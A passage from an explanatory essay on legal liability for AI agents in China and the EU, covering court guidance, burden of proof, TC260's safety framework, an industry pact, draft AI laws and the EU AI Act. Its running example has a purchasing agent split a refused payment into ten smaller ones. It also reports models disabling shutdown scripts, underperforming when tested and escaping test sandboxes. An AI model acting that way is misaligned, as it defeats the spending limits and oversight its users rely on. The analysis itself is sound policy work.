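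The Court Opinion doesn't change the driver's duty, but it makes clearer that the manufacturer may also have to pay. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault combine to cause the same harm, the victim can sue the driver together with the manufacturer or seller. *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (CCTV News, 2026) gives Article 1172 of the Civil Code as the main basis. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV (2026) that each defendant pays according to its share of responsibility, or an equal share if nobody can determine the proportions.

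If a pedestrian suffers 300,000 yuan of harm that insurance doesn't cover, and the judge finds the driver 60% responsible and the manufacturer 40%, the driver owes 180,000 yuan and the manufacturer 120,000. If the driver can't pay, the pedestrian can't collect the driver's share from the manufacturer, although she could if the two were jointly liable. The court's wording also allows claims under provisions other than Article 1172, so a judge might find joint liability if, for example, the defect alone would have caused all the harm.

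Liu Xi's headline declares last-second blame-shifting a thing of the past, which is optimistic. The victim still has to prove a defect, and the Court Opinion doesn't classify a late handover as one. There is a strong argument that it should count, because no driver can look up, understand the traffic and brake within a second. (An agent that asks a distracted worker to approve a payment it has misdescribed creates a similar problem, though with less broken glass.)

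New standards may make some defects easier to prove. A mandatory national standard on combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Product Quality Law, a product that fails a national or industry standard meant to protect people and property is defective. A victim who shows that a car failed the standard doesn't have to prove that its design was unreasonably dangerous.

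A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations by a fully automated car while its automated function is active. It would treat a car with only assistance functions like any other car. These provisions cover traffic violations such as running a red light, so they don't by themselves determine who compensates an injured cyclist.

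Under the Court Opinion, consumers can also sue a manufacturer or seller if false or misleading claims about a car's automation harm their rights. Some sellers have advertised cars that only assist the driver as "self-driving", which encourages buyers to relax. General consumer law also prohibits misleading advertising, so it could apply to software companies that promise "hands-free" shopping. The employer in the cartridge purchase could not use consumer law because it bought the agent for its business.

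### Free code

The Supreme People's Court was more lenient towards people who publish software for free. When judges assess liability for open-source AI software, they look at the licence, the restrictions on rights, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. Judges may find someone not liable if they provided code modules for free and publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks, People's Court Daily reports.

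Shen defends the exemption because open code helps others build new things and the person who gives it away can't control what happens next. Both reasons apply to Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, but not to a cloud company that charges for a ready-made installation and can change its settings. A judge should treat that company like any other provider.

The exemption appears in the intellectual property part of the Court Opinion, so it is uncertain how far judges will apply it to other harm. If a free AI agent deletes a year of someone's photographs, the developer may rely on the exemption, and the user may have no one else to hold responsible because they operated the software themselves.

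### Who has to prove it

The three standards of liability require different evidence from each side.

| Claim | Standard | The injured party proves | The defendant proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wastes money, and no special statute applies | Fault | Fault, harm and causation | Nothing at first, though it will want to answer the evidence |
| A company unlawfully processes personal information | Presumed fault | The infringement, harm and causation | That it was not at fault |
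| A defective product injures someone, who sues the producer | No-fault | The defect, harm and causation | A statutory defence, such as that science could not yet have revealed the defect |

Even under the strictest standard, the injured party has to prove something difficult. An injured pedestrian, for example, has to show what was wrong with the car, though not that the car company was careless, and the company has the data she needs.

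The Supreme People's Court addressed this problem for cars by allowing judges to require manufacturers, sellers or operators to provide true and complete records from the driving system, as far as the case needs them, to establish the cause of an accident. According to Zhao, a developer that denies infringement in a copyright case may have to produce evidence about its training data, training records and how the model operates.

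If an agent spends too much, the injured party can use the ordinary rules of civil procedure to seek evidence. The Supreme People's Court's 2019 provisions on civil evidence let a party ask the judge to order its opponent to hand over documents or electronic data. If the opponent refuses without good reason, the judge may accept the applicant's account of what the records contain. But the applicant must identify the records, explain what they would prove and show that the opponent has them. An office that doesn't know how the agent works internally may not know whether the provider keeps a log of blocked orders or what that log is called.

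According to People's Court Daily, Article 17 of the Court Opinion requires judges to guide the parties to submit complete evidence on time, and to use appraisers, expert assistants and technical investigators on specialised questions. An investigator who knows how agents work can tell the office which records to ask for.

However, companies can lawfully delete their network logs after six months, while an injured party generally has three years to sue. An employer that discovers the surplus cartridges during an annual stocktake may therefore find that the provider has already deleted the relevant logs. As soon as it notices a problem, the employer should ask the provider in writing to preserve them. A provider that deletes logs after such a request will find the deletion much harder to justify.

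### The cartridge purchase in court

Suppose the supplier won't take back the nine surplus boxes, which cost 43,200 yuan, and the employer sues the agent's provider. The cartridges still work, so a judge would reduce any damages by the value of what the office can use or resell.

The employer can sue in tort or for breach of the service agreement. The contract claim is probably safer, because the loss is purely financial and the Hangzhou court was cautious about such losses in tort. Breach of contract also generally doesn't require fault. Fault still matters in a contract claim, however, because the provider might argue that it was paid to handle the employer's affairs, in which case Article 929 of the Civil Code requires fault. The provider might also rely on a clause in the user agreement that excludes its liability, but the Code makes such a clause void for property loss that the provider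 caused intentionally or through gross negligence.

#### The provider had no check on split payments

In this version, the software compared each payment with the 5,000 yuan limit but did not add the payments up. The agent was autonomous enough to respond to a refusal without asking anyone, and the settings page did not show that the limit applied to each payment separately. The risk was foreseeable in general terms, since agents were already known to look for ways around obstacles. A running total is simple to program. The worker had set what looked like a sensible limit and saw none of the ten payments before they went through.

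The provider was at fault on these facts and should pay most or all of the remaining loss. A judge might reduce the amount if the employer had also been careless, for example by ignoring several payment alerts that would have let it cancel the order.

The employer could prove much of this without seeing the provider's code. The payment firm's records show one refusal followed by ten payments of 4,800 yuan. The employer could also set up the agent again, give it another order over the limit, preferably with a cooperative supplier, and film what happens. The provider might say the software has since changed, but it would need its own records to show what the earlier version did.

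#### The user had switched the check off

Now suppose the provider did supply a running total, turned on by default, and the worker switched it off after it had blocked several legitimate orders. The provider had warned on screen that the agent could then exceed the limit by making several payments. The provider had therefore taken an effective precaution and explained the danger of removing it. The worker could foresee the loss and could have prevented it by leaving the running total on.

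The employer should bear most of the loss this time. When it sues the provider, it can't separate itself from the worker's choice, because managing the agent was part of the worker's job. If it didn't want staff to change the setting, it could have allowed only an administrator to do so.

A judge could still find the provider partly at fault if it knew from earlier incidents that its agent tended to split payments the system had just refused, and failed to correct it. The worker switched off a check on split payments but didn't ask the agent to do this. If the button for switching off the check was labelled "faster checkout", the worker couldn't have learned of the risk from the label, and the result would be much closer to the first version.

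The evidence would also be easier to obtain than in the first version, at least for the provider. Its settings log would show which account switched off the check and when, so the provider would have good reason to bring the log to court. Companies tend to produce records promptly when those records help them, so a judge who receives only the settings log should ask for the payment log from the same day.

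### Whether injured people should have to prove fault

Zhao reports that the Supreme People's Court chose fault to avoid placing too much liability on a technology and industry at an early stage. According to Shen, the most disputed issue during drafting was whether the rules might hold back technology and industry. He welcomes the result because a company that has done nothing wrong doesn't have to pay. Under a stricter rule, a small developer might have to compensate people for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might decide not to release a useful product.

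That argument is stronger for small developers than for the industry as a whole. Xinhua valued the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, and counted over 6,600 companies by June 2026. The largest can afford to test their agents, keep good records and pay for some accidents, and their mistakes affect the most people.

The main objection to a fault test is that an injured person may be right that a provider was careless and still lose, because the proof is on the provider's servers. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, told Xinhua that consumers can't all be expected to become experts at spotting deception. He was talking about consumer protection, but an office manager is no more likely to be an expert in how an agent responds to blocked payments.

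The Supreme People's Court could only partly answer this objection, because introducing presumed-fault or no-fault liability for all AI would have required a statute. But it could have told judges more about when to infer fault from the circumstances, which the existing rules on civil evidence already allow. Ten identical payments within seconds of a refusal are good evidence that somebody left out a control. If judges regularly draw that inference and expect the provider to offer another explanation, fault liability will be much less harsh than it sounds.

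#### Presumed fault

Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, made a similar proposal for cars before the Court Opinion appeared. He wants the party with more information to carry more of the burden of proof, since drivers usually lack the vehicle's full data. The manufacturer could still use that data to show that a driver had failed to take over or had used the system where it wasn't meant to work.

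The proposal would suit agents well. In the second version of the cartridge purchase, a provider with a running total, a clear warning and complete logs could easily defend itself. A provider without logs would struggle to do so, which would give it a reason to start keeping them. Storing a record of payments and refusals costs very little compared with running a large language model, though small developers might still complain about the expense. The argument for presumed fault is therefore strong where an agent spends money or changes important records, and weaker for a free program that suggests recipes.

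#### A standard for the AI's own conduct

Liu Ruishuang (刘瑞爽) examines liability for medical AI in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025). Chinese law on medical harm uses fault as the general rule and the two stricter standards as supplements. Liu would keep this arrangement where the AI isn't autonomous enough to change who is treating the patient or what caused the harm. He argues that when a highly autonomous system does change causation, the existing rules no longer fit and keeping them would upset the balance between doctors and patients. He wants legislation to give AI operators compliance duties and set a standard for a "reasonable AI".

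Such a standard would let a judge assess what the system did without reading its code or first working out why it acted. A reasonable purchasing agent would stop and ask when an order exceeded the limit, but this one split the order. Somebody would have to write the standard, though, and a detailed one couldn't cover both a hospital's diagnostic system and an office's shopping agent. General rules such as "do not work around a refusal" may be the most useful part.

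#### No-fault liability and insurance

A supporter of no-fault liability would go further and make the provider pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, because the provider earns money from the agent, can spread losses across its customers, and knows better than they do how often things go wrong. The Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee accepted part of this reasoning. According to People's Court Daily, it insisted that companies can't take the profits without the responsibility, but it was defending liability for companies that ignore obvious infringement.

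No-fault liability makes most sense where an accident can injure someone who never agreed to use the machine, such as a pedestrian. It fits general-purpose agents less well. The provider may not know whether a customer will use its agent to buy cartridges or a warehouse, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones. No-fault liability would also make the provider's precautions matter less in court, although the provider would still have a financial reason to take them.

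Insurance could compensate people without settling these questions first, as it already does under Chinese traffic law. After an accident, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit, then any commercial insurer, and the person at fault covers the rest. An agent that can spend money could come with similar cover for small losses. This would be particularly useful in a dispute over 43,200 yuan, where an expert examination of the software could cost much of the sum at stake. The insurer could still pursue the provider afterwards. Because it would see claims from many offices, it could infer from repeated claims for surplus stationery that the worker in the first case had probably not misread the settings.

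## September to December 2026: a safety framework, an industry pact and the debate over an AI law

On 14 September 2026, a week after the Court Opinion, TC260 published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the dangers of AI, including those of agents, and recommends ways to reduce them. The recommendations could help judges decide whether a provider took reasonable precautions, but companies don't have to follow them. A pact on agents that 20 organisations launched in November is also voluntary, and China still has no general AI law that could make such advice binding.

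### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules. Version 1.0 covered flaws within AI systems and dangers from their use.

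Version 2.0 kept this structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). An office shopping agent's purpose would carry little risk, but its autonomy and a million customers could still raise its grade. The Agent Policy sorts agents mainly by field, so it could fail to account for autonomy and scale.

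The 2025 version also discussed job losses, weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The Agent Policy gave users a final say eight months later. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

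Version 3.0 of the safety framework gives agents their own heading. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains why. He says that large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, and that what an agent does online now affects the physical world.

The new version also has political backing. The CAC guided the drafting, and its data and technology support centre took part, according to Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi Jinping had called for the same four measures at an AI conference that summer, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute concerned about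 AI escaping human control.

### The dangers of agents in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists four groups of agent risks. The first concerns identity and permissions. An agent may have more access than it needs, or someone may steal its credentials. The second concerns reasoning and planning. The agent may misunderstand the user's intention, stray from the task or let an attacker replace its goal. The third is that attackers may tamper with the agent's tools or with the data those tools return. The fourth concerns the agent's memory, which may become distorted, absorb false information or leak.

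In its chapter on models, TC260 says that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that edited or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working. Other models in these reports detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and some broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

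A separate entry covers agents that launch unrequested cyberattacks while pursuing a legitimate task. Splitting the printer cartridge order was far less serious, but it followed the same pattern of getting around a safeguard to reach a harmless goal.

TC260 treats rule-breaking as a flaw in the model, so the model's developer seems the natural party to correct it. Excessive permissions are an application risk, which a provider or deployer can reduce without changing the model. The payment splitting required both problems, since a model inclined to get around refusals could do little harm if the payment system added up its spending. TC260 doesn't say how the companies should share the cost when the model and the application are both at fault.

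It mentions unclear responsibility in its discussion of robots, warning that people may have no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident. Its four groups of agent risks include nothing similar, although an agent without a body can create the same uncertainty.

### What TC260 recommends

TC260 wants model and algorithm developers, service providers and users each to have their own safety responsibilities. Its guidelines have separate parts on developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. An employer that installs an agent for its own staff may do all of the last three, so the advice may apply to it as well as to technology companies.

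Companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). They should be able to detect, locate and deal with problems, which requires traceable records and an emergency plan. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Tests should change as the technology does, because an agent may gain new tools after it passes.

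The division of work also depends on whether a model is open. TC260 notes that outsiders struggle to inspect a closed model's safety mechanisms and users can't adjust them, which leaves most of the work to its developer. Anyone who downloads an open model may weaken or remove its safety mechanisms, so a company that builds a purchasing agent on one has to check whether they are still there.

Outside checks will be only as good as the available tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. Until such tests exist, a provider that has its agent verified, as advised, may still learn little about whether the agent splits payments.

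Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wants industry bodies to collect cases and send incident notices to users and security companies. This would be inexpensive and useful. For example, an office notified about agents splitting blocked orders could have set a daily limit on its account before buying any cartridges.

### How voluntary advice becomes a duty

No regulator can fine a company simply for ignoring the framework, but Wen expects officials to use it as a yardstick, a view he repeats in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He also thinks that following it will help companies win users' trust. In court, a provider that let an agent make repeated payments with no cap on the total could find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, now that TC260 has described models that break rules to finish a task.

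Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labels for AI-generated content, were in force by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

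Labels are a favourable example because regulators had required them for some synthetic media since 2023 and mainly had to work out the details. Agents are a harder case. When the CAC proposed a mandatory standard for them in March, participants couldn't agree on what an agent was.

### The industry pact

On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations launched the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, led the group, which includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments:

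- establish ways to verify and trust agents
- build shared infrastructure that connects them
- make different companies' agents work together
- strengthen security
- improve internal management and oversight
- protect users' data and consumer rights
- bring agents into more industries
- widen access to basic agent technology

Half of the list is about making and connecting more agents. These aims can conflict with the others, because an agent that works with every shop and bank can also do damage in more places. The academy has its own interest in shared infrastructure, because it began trials of an identity network for agents in October.

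The founders agreed to take the lead in keeping these promises and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public. ChinaTechNews doesn't mention inspections, fines or expulsion for members that break them. Public oversight is also difficult, because a customer can see that an agent bought too much but not whether the company had "improved" its internal management beforehand.

The companies understand the problem. At the computing conference Li Xinling covered in October, Xiao Yajun, deputy head of Huawei's cybersecurity and privacy department, said the biggest challenge was keeping agents within their set boundaries. The pact would help users more if it specified some boundaries. August's convention on agent payments is narrower but more useful here, because it calls on payment firms to agree with each user on the limits of an agent's authority.

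Even so, a founder of the pact has publicly accepted that verifying agents and protecting users are part of its job. If it later argues in court that nobody in the industry does these things, the other side will presumably cite the pact as evidence against it.

### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators enforced existing AI rules more actively in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the increase to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The CAC's April campaign concerned paperwork, labels and content, and the "agents" that Shanghai's regulator removed in June were mostly chatbot characters.

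None of these published actions punished a company for a task its agent carried out wrongly, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Local authorities may have handled such cases without publicizing them.

An inspector can find a missing label by opening an app and can identify exactly which labelling rule the provider broke. The cartridge purchase would appear only in private records, and even with those, the inspector would struggle to identify an AI rule that the provider had broken. A rise in enforcement therefore gives agent providers good reason to check their paperwork, but little reason yet to check how their agents spend money.

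### Three drafts of an AI law

A general AI law could supply the missing rule. Groups of scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law and Nanjing University have each written a draft, but none has official status. The Nanjing draft, the most recent, appeared on 9 April 2026. It runs to 13 pages and the other two to about 30, according to AI Safety in China.

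The drafts divide duties differently. The academy's first version, from 2023, focused on developers and providers and would have required permits for products and services on a "negative list". The 2024 draft from the University of Political Science and Law added heavier duties for "critical AI", such as systems used in important infrastructure. The Nanjing scholars' draft assigns separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users in Articles 29 to 36.

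By naming deployers, the Nanjing draft would fill the gap that the 2023 measures on generative AI left for internal use. An employer that builds its own purchasing agent would have duties as a deployer, separate from those of the company that made the model and of the worker who typed the instruction. The draft also gives rights to people affected by AI (Articles 37 to 42) and restricts how the state may use it (Articles 48 to 51). Both sets of provisions would be relevant to the shopkeeper whose permit a county's agent wrongly rejected.

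However, the Nanjing draft is a "basic law", which states principles and leaves the details to later instruments such as departmental rules. Dividing duties among four roles therefore wouldn't settle whether a provider should apply a spending limit to each payment or to the whole task, and a later rule would have to specify that. Chen Kun, the draft's lead author, had earlier proposed three further statutes alongside it, on regulating risk, promoting innovation and using AI in the public sector.

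It is also unclear whether the cartridge agent would count as high-risk. Article 26 covers activities that affect life, safety or major property, and uses in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare. It also covers automated decision-making that may cause systemic risk. One office buying too much stationery fits none of these categories, but a flaw in a shopping agent used by a million offices might come closer to posing a systemic risk.

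Even a short statute could change who pays for harm caused by agents, for example by introducing presumed fault. It could also give ministries a firmer legal basis for new duties.

### Whether a law would come too soon

Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a single AI law. One said the "conditions are not ripe", and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". According to AI Safety in China's summary of the argument, such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

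TC260's experience supports them. It rewrote its framework twice in two years and gave agents their own heading only in the third version. A detailed statute passed in 2024 would probably have dealt mostly with chatbots, and amending a statute takes much longer than publishing a new framework.

The objection that an AI law would be too rigid is strong against a law that lists technical safeguards, but much weaker against one that allocates responsibility. The E-Commerce Law's article on automatic information systems dates from 2018 and still provides a reasonable way to decide who is bound by an AI agent's order. Rules on who must keep records or prove fault could last as long.

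Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, accepts that China will legislate but objects to starting from a list of risks. In *中國人工智能立法* (孫笑俠, 2026) he separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智). He thinks much of the danger comes from highly capable systems with poor judgement, especially in work that needs both ability and judgement. The cartridge agent fits this description, since it could make ten payments in a row but didn't understand what the limit was for.

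Sun wants the law to classify systems by the maturity of their abilities and judgement as well as by their use. Judgement, auditing and fair procedure would come before efficiency in finance, whereas efficiency could come first in industry and the media. He would keep liability mainly with developers, deployers or users, because being able to act doesn't make a system a responsible party.

He admits that nobody can measure judgement directly, so he suggests observable substitutes, including whether a system can explain its decisions and correct its own mistakes. A language model's explanations are a poor test because they may not be true. Correcting mistakes is a better test because a tester can block an order and watch what the agent does next.

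Sun also says that fear of AI often rests on a mistake about probability, because people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and loss of control all happening together, which is less likely than any one of them. That is true, but it's an argument against panic more than against regulation. A legislator can require spending controls without believing that agents will also cause mass unemployment.

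### What the government has announced

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that had helped issue the Agent Policy, said China would speed up AI legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says the plans cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and include ethical guidance and safety standards for the whole life of a system. The government intends to review the rules regularly and replace outdated ones. It gave no timetable.

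The government could speed up legislation without passing one general law, by covering the same subjects in several statutes or in amendments to existing ones. Both supporters and opponents of a single law can therefore find something they like in the statement. Regular reviews would partly answer the complaint about rigidity, if officials carry them out.

New filing requirements may come sooner. The Communist Party's central cyberspace commission has issued a plan for 2026 to 2030 that promises to improve assessment and filing for agents, on-device models and human-like services. Zhao Jingwu reports this in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (赵精武, 2026), a Legal Daily article. He argues that agents' security is not a private matter for companies and their users, because an agent can search for weaknesses and write fraudulent emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour. But he notes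 that the technology, the business models and the division of work in the industry have not settled.

The filing rules will be hard to write because a filing needs a named company, and several companies may have built one agent. If regulators ask only the company that sells the finished service to file, they will know whom to contact when something goes wrong, but they will still miss agents that companies build for internal use.

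## The European Union: duties along the supply chain and liability for defects

The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since August 2024, while China is still debating one. The Act divides duties among the companies behind an AI system. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective software. The two laws protect a worker injured by an agent much more than an employer whose money the agent wastes.

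### Agents as models and systems

EU legislators wrote the AI Act before agents became widespread and did not give them a separate category. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains why the Act still covers them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, and its interface makes the combination an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

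Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system may not capture what agents do on their own. The definition refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A payment isn't on that list, but "such as" leaves the list open, and an agent that splits an order has made a decision in any ordinary sense.

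The Act places duties on the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system professionally. In the cartridge purchase, these would be the model company, the company that sells the agent, and the employer. The office worker has no duties under the Act. An employer that builds an agent for its own staff also counts as a provider, so the Act covers internal use, which China's 2023 measures on generative AI left out.

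### Duties in force and duties postponed

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties.

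| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Not to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
| To document models, inform companies that build on them, and manage systemic risks | Model providers | August 2025 |
| To tell people that they are dealing with an AI | System providers | August 2026 |
| To mark AI-generated content | System providers | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
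| Logging, human oversight and risk management for Annex III uses | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on manipulation could already protect the pensioner whose AI companion asks to order a massage chair. The duty to disclose AI would apply to the cartridge purchase only if the agent had written to a person at the supplier rather than filled in a web shop's order form.

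Model providers have extra duties if their model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it carries systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice details these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must test how a model behaves when it has tools and a goal to pursue over time, and always assess the risk of losing control of it.

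They must also decide who inside the company oversees, owns and monitors each systemic risk, and who provides independent assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Knowing who held these roles would be very useful to an investigator after a catastrophe, but the duty covers only systemic risks, which would hardly include an order for a hundred printer cartridges.

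From December 2027, a high-risk agent must record events automatically. Its provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, the same minimum that China sets for network logs. The provider must design the agent so that people can understand its limits, watch it work, overrule it and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, and suspend the agent if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

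Many agents will be exempt from these duties at first. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers often replace an agent's model without changing the rest of the product, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant design change.

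The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would supervise HubSpot's agents, which run on OpenAI's models. The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR, a private organisation that mainly tests for dangers from agents, employs 30 people for that alone.

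### A general-purpose agent in a high-risk job

A general-purpose agent can both buy stationery and sort job applications, so it is hard to say what its provider "intends" it for. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed counting high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently rule those uses out. The system would then be high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promotes it.

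The cartridge agent's classification would therefore depend partly on how the provider markets it. It isn't high-risk if the provider sells it as an agent that orders office supplies, but it probably is if sold as an agent that can do any office job, even in an office that only uses it to buy cartridges.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a different reading, in which users define the intended purpose because they choose what a multi-purpose tool does. This reading would spare providers a lot of work, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3 of the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends.

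An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Suppose the brochure mentions only office supplies, but a manager tells the agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the employer has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. It has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

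A provider that words its exclusion well can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. The employer would be left with an agent it may not know how to test. That seems fair if the manager ignored a plain warning, but less fair if the agent accepted the task without objection. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which applies only from December 2027.

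### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system whose limits and risks are fairly stable once it is on sale. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that people give it later, and its behaviour can change as it works, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) calls "runtime behavioural drift". The Chinese Agent Policy has a similar weakness, since it sorts agents mainly by field.

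The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense only if there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict. The objection is weaker for the cartridge agent, because the correct answer was ten cartridges, not a hundred. Gardhouse and colleagues think the separate requirement of robustness, meaning resilience to errors and to problems with other systems, is closer to what agents need. An agent that responds to a blocked payment by splitting it would do badly on a good test of robustness.

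Their criticism of the Act's rules on human oversight is more serious. Providers must design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out elaborate measures. The criticism may be slightly harsh, because a deployer that ignores a stop procedure in the instructions has broken its duty to follow them. But oversight still depends heavily on how well the provider wrote those instructions.

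Under the Act, an agent should also halt in a "safe state" when someone presses its stop button. If someone presses it after the agent has made six of ten payments, there is no safe state to return to. The buyer can only stop at six boxes or let the agent buy all ten.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that companies supplying tools to agents mostly fall outside the roles the Act defines. The Act relies on contracts to make these suppliers share information with the provider of a high-risk system. The Omnibus added fines for breaking the duties to cooperate and to sign such contracts. The maximum for a large company is 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is far more than the fines in China's AI rules. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model.

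The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient for agents and says the AI Office will consider new strategies if they become necessary. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the Act applies to agents, but it doesn't address the objection from Gardhouse and colleagues, who accept that the Act applies but doubt that its duties will work.

The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue. A person harmed by an agent can complain to an authority but must rely on another law to claim compensation.

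### Software as a product

The Product Liability Directive is such a law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Peter Steinberger would therefore not be liable for giving away OpenClaw's code, while a company that sells a ready-made installation could be.

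The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and judges must consider the product's ability to learn after the sale. If the defect in the cleaning robot that learned to block a fire door came from software the maker still controlled, the maker could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, as it might in China. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

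Injured people can also claim against several companies. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault even if someone else built it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can be liable as the maker of a component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU is also liable. An injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies, which must then divide the cost among themselves.

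The directive limits the losses that people can claim for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for work

If a commercial agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether they can also claim for distress. They can't claim for money the agent spent, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will apply to existing agents for some time.

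### What the injured person has to prove

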